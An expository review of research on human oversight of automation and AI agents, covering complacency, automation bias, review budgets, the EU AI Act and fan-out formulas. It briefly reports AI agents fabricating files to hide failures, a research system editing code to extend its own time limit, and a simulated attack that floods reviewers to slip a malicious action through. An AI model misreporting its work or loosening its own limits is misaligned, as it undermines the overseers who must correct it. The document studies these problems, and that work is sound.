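Complacency, in this research, means checking automation too little because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the system's failures.

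This experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and some of the constant systems were consistently unreliable. It therefore doesn't show that reliable automation makes operators complacent, though people often cite it as proof. An agent that makes mistakes at a steady rate might make operators as complacent as a very good one would.

When the participants had nothing else to do, they detected the failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. The poor detection therefore came from dividing attention. The National Academies committee describes a "multitasking effect", in which automation frees people for other tasks and those tasks draw their attention away from the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues studied a single automated function, but their finding probably applies more directly to groups of agents than Mackworth's does, because each additional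 agent is another task.

Still, looking less often at something that seldom fails can be a sensible way to divide attention. A supervisor with one careless agent and nine careful ones should spend more time on the careless one. Calling the supervisor complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked the others, and a missed failure doesn't provide one by itself.

### Accepting what the system reports

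A complacent supervisor checks the system too rarely. Automation bias can affect even an attentive supervisor, who relies on the system's report instead of checking for themselves. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem that the system did not report, and errors of commission, where they follow the system's advice despite contrary evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task using gauges that were always correct. Half also had an automated aid that usually pointed out events and recommended what to do. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though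 the gauges showed it was wrong.

The students with the aid had all the information the others had, but they did worse on the events the aid missed. A supervisor reading a coordinating agent's summary is in a similar position if the summary leaves something out, except that the correct information may be in a long log instead of on a gauge in front of them. The experiment involved only one aid, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between several agents would prompt people to check, although Narayanan and Feigh's storm-relief experiment suggests that it can.

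### Coming back into the loop

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The level of control varied in five steps, from no automation to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

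People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control while the system was working lost less awareness. Participants under full automation had seen the basic information but understood its meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the change from working actively with the information to receiving it passively. This would explain why a supervisor can watch an agent's log for an hour and still need to start from the beginning when something breaks.

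Gaube and colleagues rank this kind of handover as the least demanding of three forms of effective oversight. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and combining human and machine judgment to outperform either alone is hardest. An organisation that can't rely on handover should therefore be cautious about promising the other two.

Slow recovery matters much less if the work can wait. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for processes that operators can stop easily and cheaply. A coding agent working on a separate copy of a program can stop for a day while the developer reads what it did. An agent changing a live payment system is more like an aircraft in flight, where stopping is not an option and someone has to stabilise the situation. If a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge says the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the system if a reliable response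 is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Better automation and worse failures

The four mechanisms suggest that what helps a company on ordinary days hurts it on bad ones. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for this pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked automated systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system does more of one stage of a task or takes over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

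As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though the effect on workload was weaker. When the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were both worse at higher degrees of automation. These declines seemed most likely when systems went from analysing information to choosing actions. Most AI agents are well past that point, since people use them to avoid choosing each step themselves.

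Mica Endsley later drew a stronger conclusion, which she called the automation conundrum. The National Academies committee quotes her as saying that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to have the important information and be able to take over. As automation improves, people have less reason to monitor the system and get less practice at taking over.

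However, a supervisor can get worse at taking over while the whole system gets safer. Here are some invented figures for an agent that improves twice:

| Agent | Errors in 10,000 actions | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Much better | 10 | 10% | 9 |

After the first improvement, more errors get through, because the agent makes 60% fewer errors but the supervisor misses 60% of them instead of 20%. After the second, fewer errors get through even though the supervisor catches almost none of them. Once the agent makes fewer than 20 errors, fewer get through than at the start even if the supervisor misses them all. Endsley's conclusion is therefore an argument against counting on the supervisor to catch the remaining errors, not against reliable agents. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that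 these errors will often be the difficult ones. Their severity matters as well as their number, since nine errors that each destroy a database would be worse than 20 spelling mistakes.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experiments like those in the meta-analysis to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. A collective of AI agents seems to fit that description. The 18 experiments also compare degrees of automation, not numbers of automated systems, so they don't measure how steep the trade-off becomes with fifty agents.

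### Why reorganising the agents is not enough

Suppose a company puts a coordinating agent in charge of twenty others. The human supervisor has fewer messages to read, but now has to watch one agent that usually reports correctly, and people stop checking when reports are usually correct. A second agent could check the first, but then someone has to notice when the second one fails. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarm systems.

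Plays reduce the number of instructions, but the National Academies committee warns that they may reduce situation awareness, because supervisors queue up more tasks and may be less likely to notice when they need to intervene. Explanations have a similar weakness because, as the committee points out, greater transparency helps only once the person is already paying attention to the system. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the task directed people's attention to each recommendation in turn, whereas a supervisor of fifty agents has to choose which explanations to open.

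This evidence does not prove that roles, shared models and explanations are useless. The OFFSET commanders could not have directed a hundred vehicles without group commands. But directing vehicles was the part of the job that software made easier, while these experiments are about a different part, noticing that something has gone wrong.

### From cockpits to language-model agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper argues that extended use of AI systems weakens the judgment, awareness and skill that oversight needs, and that the design of current agents makes this worse. It is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's research.

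The claim about present conditions is fairly well supported. Agents ask for repeated approvals, produce more material than people can review, and leave the same person both to pursue a goal and to check for harm. Interviews have found developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These are shortcuts in supervision, but interviews at one point in time can't show that the developers used to supervise agents better.

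Mitchell and colleagues support the claim about decline with research into older automation and other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. They call this initial evidence, and writing with a chatbot is quite different from supervising agents for a year. The slogan also combines two possible causes of decline: reviewing agents' code and no longer writing one's own. A developer may lose skill because agents now write all the code, whether or not the developer reviews it, and careful review might even slow the loss. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare those who review agents' work closely with those who only use it.

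Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that autopilots don't have. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. If a company counts that approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which supervisors then approve even faster. There is evidence for some of the steps, such as people's preference for models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop only as a possibility.

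They cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. Bainbridge described how an automatic controller can hide a growing fault without any intent to deceive, by correcting for it until nobody can control it. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A language model that fills a gap with plausible text hides the failure instead, whether or not its training encouraged concealment.

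Most of the paper concerns one person using one agent system. It notes that agents working together can fail because one doesn't pass on information or ask for it, but it gives no measurements of how a supervisor's attention changes as the number of agents grows. Its account of groups therefore relies on two inferences, one from older machines to language-model agents and the other from one system to many.

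### How far the remedies help

#### Training and practice

Training can preserve skill, but it seems to do much less for attention. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. More procedures would not be enough, because procedures can't cover every case, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the field of human factors, which tends to treat variation in what people do as a liability even though its solutions depend on people's ability to adapt.

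*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. An experienced developer may therefore be better at fixing an agent's mistakes but not much more likely to look for them.

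#### Handing work back to people

Adaptive automation changes how much of a task the system does while the task is under way. It might return a job to the operator at set times, after a critical event, or when sensors detect signs that the operator's attention is slipping. The National Academies committee cites studies in which such changes reduced workload, kept people more engaged during the manual periods and helped them retain skills.

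The effect of regular manual control on awareness is less clear. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task while watching a gauge. The system alternated between manual control and one of five levels of automation. According to the National Academies, David Kaber and Mica Endsley found in research on combining levels of automation with periods of manual control that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the time spent under automation mainly affected workload. So regular manual periods may even out people's workload without much improving their understanding during automated periods. Sharing each decision between person and computer keeps people better informed than full automation does, but the National Academies committee judges that this generally isn't enough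 to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

In adaptable automation, the person decides when to take work back. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that this generally gave better performance and lower workload than letting the system decide, though few studies had compared the two. But people can be too busy to make the change when they most need to.

These results come mainly from people working with one automated task, and the method is harder to use with many tasks. A supervisor who did ten minutes of each agent's work by hand every two hours would need 200 minutes to cover twenty agents, but would have only 120. The supervisor could rotate through the agents, a few each day, but would then be out of practice with the rest.

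#### Making people think before they approve

Other designers try to keep the supervisor mentally active while the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having supervisors write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, or asking them what evidence would change their minds. These methods directly address the passivity that Endsley and Kiris blamed, but they take time and people may dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to stop them relying on AI too much.

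A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that automation could improve drivers' situation awareness compared with manual driving if they were motivated or instructed to look for objects around them. When they took up other tasks, their awareness fell below that of manual drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that more recent findings on partly automated cars are mixed. Deliberate attention can evidently help with one vehicle, but a supervisor of many agents can't attend closely to one without neglecting the others.

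Planting known errors in an agent's work would at least show how often the supervisor misses them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or more training. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might help supervisors stay vigilant. But Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company might avoid some of this distrust by telling supervisors that some errors will be planted and revealing each one soon afterwards, so that they don't blame the agent for it.

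#### Alarms

Of these remedies, alarms have the strongest case because they don't require continuous attention. The National Academies committee says that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from the centre of their vision. A sound or a prominent message addresses most of these causes. A simple alarm when an agent asks a question would have solved the problem for the developer whose agent sat idle for twenty minutes.

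An alarm triggered by failed tests would not have helped with the other agent, whose tests treated a fault as correct behaviour and therefore passed. An alarm can detect only what its designer thought to measure, and a supervisor who gets used to relying on it may stop looking for anything else. Missing an event because the system didn't report it is one form of automation bias.

Alarms also need design work as the group grows. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and she wanted software to analyse the alarms before presenting them. If one coding agent changes a shared file and breaks the work of twelve others, the supervisor may receive twelve alarms and none for the agent that caused them. Software could group the twelve alarms and trace them to the shared file. The supervisor would still need time to find out why the agent changed it, so the other agents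 should stop building on that file until the reason is known.

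## The case for oversight by organisations rather than lone supervisors

A supervisor who receives twelve alarms because of one bad change can stop the other agents only if the company has provided the authority and a working stop command. The company also chose how many agents the supervisor watches, which events trigger an alarm, and how much time the supervisor has to investigate. Advocates of oversight by organisations base their case on these choices. They argue that because human attention is limited, companies should design the agents and the job around that limit instead of asking the supervisor to concentrate harder.

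### What a supervisor can't supply alone

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue for this view in a report that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They list four things that effective oversight requires:

- Knowledge of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail.
- Observation of what it is doing, including its assumptions and intermediate steps.
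- Control over what it may do, such as which files it can open and which actions need approval.
- Intervention in time to pause, redirect or undo its work before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, since nobody can use a pause button well without knowing what the agent has done. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on intervention and, to a lesser extent, control. A confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of an agent's work, and agents that finish without interrupting anyone have a market advantage.

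Passi and Singh therefore claim that companies make users responsible for agents without giving them the means to supervise. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control, because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. But permission requests and a stop command don't give users the knowledge they need to supervise an agent or let them observe what it is doing.

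A complete log does not make it practical for one person to oversee a group of agents. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a user about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Better design can sometimes remove the need for a supervisor to notice a problem. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When some of its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A user could watch for such edits, or the builder could put the limit where the system can't change it.

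### A right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies under a small light. The agent had to find each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so anyone checking only the output would have passed it. But when the lead researcher, Ryo, went through its steps, he found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

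In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo checks such work with a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs may still alternate on the plot, and the code runs without errors.

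Ryo caught the shortcut with the single fly because he knew how biologists do this analysis and had time to read the agent's steps. His organisation had put someone with that knowledge in the job and given him that time. Passi and Singh don't think users can make up for a lack of knowledge or time by writing better instructions. The laboratory team worried that spelling out every step in a prompt would mean doing much of the scientific work for the agent, and a user who has to write such a prompt gains less by delegating.

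This is good evidence that checking agents is hard, but weaker evidence that oversight by organisations is the remedy. The team's job was to test agents, so the fieldwork doesn't show how a busy scientist would supervise them. Passi and Singh also didn't compare organisations that share out oversight with ones that leave it to users. Samir Passi also co-wrote Mitchell and colleagues' paper on declining oversight and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with developers, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another.

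### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology instead of the person.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the pipe that clogged that night had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

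Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell on them even though designers, managers and regulators had determined what they could see and do. Who gets blamed also matters for preventing the next accident, because a company that blames an operator may retrain the operator and leave the control room unchanged.

An approval button can put a developer in a similar position. If an agent's faulty tests let a bad release through, an investigator will easily find the developer's approval in the log, but may have to work harder to find out how many other requests they had that hour and who thought that number was reasonable. Elish draws her concept from a few famous accidents, so it describes a pattern to look for but doesn't show how common the pattern is.

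### Watching what passes between agents

Organisations also have to decide what to monitor. In *Coordination transparency*, published in AI and Society in January 2026, Jeremiah Bohr argues that it is a mistake to supervise a collective with tools that explain individual outputs, because its behaviour emerges from the interactions between agents. He proposes monitoring those interactions directly, through interaction logging, live coordination monitoring, intervention hooks and boundary conditions.

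For a team of coding agents, the log might record each file handed from one agent to another, with the sender and recipient. The live monitor could check for patterns such as agents waiting for one another in a circle. An intervention hook could let a person hold all messages about one file while the rest of the work continues. A boundary condition could forbid agents from passing on credentials.

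Some evidence suggests that the agents' messages contain the information needed to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so a monitor would often have had time to catch it.

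However, a language model did the analysis, and it had information that every run had failed. Successful runs probably contain contradictory messages too, and Wang and colleagues' figures don't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise on them. Frequent false alarms would add to the supervisor's work.

### When oversight saturates

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, includes among the failures of such systems "oversight saturation", in which the agents' activity outpaces people's ability to intervene.

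If agents send a team 70 requests a day and the team can review only 60, the backlog reaches 50 by the end of a five-day week. The team can let the agents wait, which defeats much of the purpose of having them, or it can review faster and less carefully. More effort might clear one week's backlog, but the queue will grow again until someone reduces the number of requests or adds reviewers, and individual supervisors can rarely do either.

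### Deciding what people review

An escalation threshold reduces the number of requests. The software scores each action or result, for example by the agent's stated confidence, and refers any that score below the threshold to a person. The number of referrals depends on how informative the score is and how often the agent is right.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much this can matter. They had 16 agent systems answer questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence in its answer. If software accepts a share c of the answers, a share a of the accepted answers are right, and reviewers correctly settle a share h of the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

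R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues set h at 0.9 and the target reliability at 76%. They used half the records to find the confidence threshold that required the fewest human reviews for each system, then tested it on the other half. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, which is 147 and 111 reviews respectively for 375 records.

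The threshold uses only stated confidence, so the difference must come from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, or how finely it graded them. Chatrath and colleagues aimed for 81% when choosing the thresholds, to leave a margin. Reaching that figure by reviewing answers at random would have meant reviewing about 48% of them for either system, so both did better than chance. A company that compared the two only on accuracy could end up reviewing a third more answers than it needed to.

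But Chatrath and colleagues assumed the reviewers' 90% success rate rather than measuring it. They also used the same rate for every review, no matter how many the reviewer had already done.

#### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops the assumption that reviewers stay equally good. This is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, C. After that, each further request lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For the request numbered n, the chance is:

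r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore has only a 50% chance of judging the 50th request correctly. Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent and varied how many the software escalated. Some dangerous actions got through because the software allowed them, and others because the tired reviewer approved them:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
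|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The best shares also wouldn't carry over to an ordinary workplace, because Turan thought 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Still, the model shows why escalating anything doubtful isn't automatically the cautious choice.

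Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When the software escalated 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. If a company doesn't set a common standard, the number of escalations may depend on which supervisor is on duty.

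#### A daily review budget

A review quota can limit how many decisions each person reviews, or require people to check a minimum share of some kind of work. Suppose a company has two reviewers who each spend three hours a day on reviews, and a careful review takes six minutes. They can do 60 reviews between them. The company keeps ten of these free for urgent questions and allocates the other 50 among the agents' 1,000 daily actions:

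| Kind of action | Actions a day | Rule | Reviews a day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hard to undo, such as deleting data | 20 | Review every one beforehand | 20 |
| Changes to shared files | 180 | Review the 22 with the lowest confidence | 22 |
| Routine work | 800 | Review eight at random | 8 |

The eight random reviews are the only way this company will learn about mistakes that agents make confidently in routine work. They add up to 40 a week. If 5% of routine actions are faulty, the chance that a week's sample includes at least one faulty action is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If 1% are faulty, the chance is only 33%. The reviewers also have to recognise the fault.

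If the company doubled the number of agents doing the same mix of work, the actions that are hard to undo would take up 40 of the 50 allocated reviews. If it tripled the number, these actions would take up all 60 reviews, including the ten for urgent questions. The company would then have to hire reviewers, slow the agents down or stop them from taking some of those actions. Otherwise, the budget would no longer match what reviewers can do.

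### Dividing the work among supervisors

A second supervisor can help by taking half the requests. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles 50 requests would misjudge about 13% of the dangerous actions if they were spread evenly among the requests. Two such reviewers handling 25 requests each would misjudge none. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the actual benefit would differ.

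In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people at Brigham Young University supervise simulated robots alone and 32 do so in pairs. In the harder version of the task, the supervisors had six robots for finding bombs in buildings and eight for clearing mines outdoors. They also had to answer questions from a "commander" every 12 or 13 seconds. The questions measured how much attention they had to spare.

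On the harder task, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions than a person working alone, reported 27% less time pressure and controlled at least 35% fewer robots at a time. But the main output, the number of mines found, averaged only 30.5 for pairs, against 28 for one person. Whetten and colleagues think the gain was small because most mines lay near the buildings' entrances and the rest were hard to find.

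For oversight, the reason to have a second supervisor is spare attention, which supervisors need to notice unexpected problems. The number of mines found probably wouldn't justify the extra person on its own. Whetten and colleagues followed the experiment with a simulation, which suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. They didn't measure whether pairs caught more of the robots' mistakes.

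Nobody told the pairs how to divide the work, but in many of them one person took most of the mines and the other most of the bombs. The more unevenly a pair shared the mine-clearing robots, the more mines it found, with a correlation of 0.89. There was no such link for bombs. The result for mines probably comes from only eight pairs, and those who chose to specialise may have been better organised in other ways, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' findings for pairs who divided their robots.

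A company could divide the work of supervising software agents by function. One person might answer escalations as they arrive, while another reads the random sample and a third manages the agents' permissions. This would keep urgent questions from interrupting careful review, but neither experiment tested this arrangement.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and safety components in certain regulated products. The article usually doesn't apply to ordinary coding agents.

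Providers, who develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name, have the main duty. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

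These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 covers all four of Passi and Singh's components and, like them, divides the work between builders and deployers, but it sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A company could therefore provide a clear display, a trained supervisor and a stop button, and still assign that supervisor more agents than anyone can follow. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such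 oversight counts as effective.

### Who answers when everyone shares responsibility

Shared responsibility can leave nobody responsible. The builder may assume that the deployer checks the agents' work, the deployer may rely on the team, and each reviewer may expect a colleague to catch what they miss. Whetten and colleagues list social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, among the known drawbacks of teamwork. Managers can also use the language of systems to avoid answering for their own decisions. A lone supervisor may have an impossible job, but knows that they are responsible for it.

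Passi and Singh recommend dividing responsibility into specific powers and assigning them in advance. An organisation should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to redo work, inspect its records, and contest a result before anyone relies on it. These people need both the time and the authority to do this work. The organisation should also adopt an agent only if it is guaranteed access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill after an accident.

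This answers the objection if each power belongs to someone who is available whenever the agents are running. A list of names can go out of date, so a company should test it, for example by ordering a halt at three in the morning and timing it. The company would also have to protect people who use these powers, because an engineer who is reprimanded for halting fifty agents over a false alarm will hesitate next time.

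The reply works less well when agents from several organisations interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can appoint someone to halt its own agents, but it can't give that person power over a supplier's agents unless the supplier agrees. On the open internet, its agents may interact with agents whose owners it can't identify.

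## How many agents one person can supervise

A company that gives someone the power to halt its agents must also decide how many agents that person should supervise. Robotics researchers calculate this number, called the fan-out, with a simple formula. The formula leaves out waiting, misplaced trust and dependence between agents, each of which can change the answer considerably.

### Deriving the formula

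The formula uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long an agent can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring its performance back to that level.

Suppose an agent works well for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Once the supervisor has dealt with agent A, A won't need them again for 10 minutes. In that time they can deal with five other agents at 2 minutes each, which makes six agents including A. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the general formula in the same way, by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time and adding one for the original robot:

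fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With the figures above, this is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Each agent takes 2 of every 12 minutes, or one-sixth of the supervisor's time, so a supervisor with six agents has no time left.

How many agents one person can supervise depends on what performance counts as acceptable. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich draw a robot's performance as a curve that falls with the time since the supervisor last attended to it. Neglect time ends where the curve crosses a minimum standard that someone has to choose. In an experiment by Crandall and colleagues with 40 students, simulated robots that followed a series of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while robots that needed a joystick, or an instruction at each junction, had fallen to zero or close to it. If a stricter standard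 cut the neglect time in the example from 10 minutes to 4, fan-out would fall from 6 to 3 with the same agents and supervisor.

Crandall and colleagues also extend the idea to mixed groups. Each agent's neglect time has to be long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others, so one unreliable agent can limit the whole group. If one agent can work alone for only 4 minutes, a supervisor who takes the agents in turn can handle only two of the 10-minute agents alongside it.

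### Counting the robots that are working

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time directly by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because, in practice, people redirected robots before they got stuck. They also gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

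Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula has no "plus one":

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

The two formulas agree if an agent keeps working while the supervisor deals with it. Its activity time in the example is then 12 minutes, and 12/2 = 6. If the agent is idle during those 2 minutes, its activity time is only 10 minutes, and 10/2 = 5. The supervisor still has six agents, but at any moment one of them is idle while it receives attention.

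Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one to deal with next
- recalling what that robot was doing and what problems it had
- working out what it should do now
- giving it the command.

Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots, because checking and recalling take longer. Suppose in the example that every additional agent adds 15 seconds to each interaction. With five agents, an interaction takes 3 minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of 4.3, so five are too many. With four, an interaction takes 2 minutes 45 seconds and the formula gives 4.6. The limit is therefore four agents instead of six, even though the agents are just as capable.

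#### Races in a maze

To test their formula, Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes for ten targets, with 18 robots available. Some earlier participants had taken their payment without really trying, so the researchers put eight people in a room and had them race for cash prizes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once:

| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
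|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

All three types had the same controls, so if the formula is right, interaction time should be about the same for each. Olsen and Wood couldn't measure interaction time directly, because much of it consists of thinking, so they calculated it from activity time and fan-out. In the first race, the calculated times differed by only about 10%, which was not statistically significant, while fan-out more than tripled. With eight people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the true times are equal, but the formula has reasonable support because interaction time varied so much less than fan-out.

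On the smaller display, people had to scroll around the maze, and the calculated effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%. It rose most for the simplest robots, whose fan-out was barely above 1. With these robots, people mostly steered a single robot and did little planning, so the formula seems to work less well when fan-out is close to 1.

A high fan-out is not always desirable. In another race, making the bouncing robots five times faster reduced fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because the robots ran into trouble sooner. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down, which would let the supervisor manage more robots, but each would get less done.

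### When more agents make the result worse

A more direct way to find the limit is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving. Olsen and Wood call this point the fan-out plateau. They proposed this measure and drew what it might look like, but did not use it in their races because finding the plateau requires many trials with each number of robots.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) compared team sizes by having sixteen people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building within eight minutes. Participants scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots left inside rose steadily with team size. Scores were highest with four to six robots.

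People with eight robots could have left two outside and matched the six-robot score. Three participants used fewer robots than they had, but most did not. On average, people with eight robots sent more than six into the building in the first minute, and in the last minute they had to hurry out robots that hadn't collected anything yet. The limit therefore came partly from poor judgment about how many robots to use. Companies can't assume that supervisors will leave surplus agents idle, so they may need to set how many agents each supervisor uses.

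The same researchers also had software calculate which robot the operator should attend to next. They concluded that the software should offer guidance rather than orders, because small changes in conditions could make its model inaccurate.

### Time that agents spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor attends to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that agents spend waiting:

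fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

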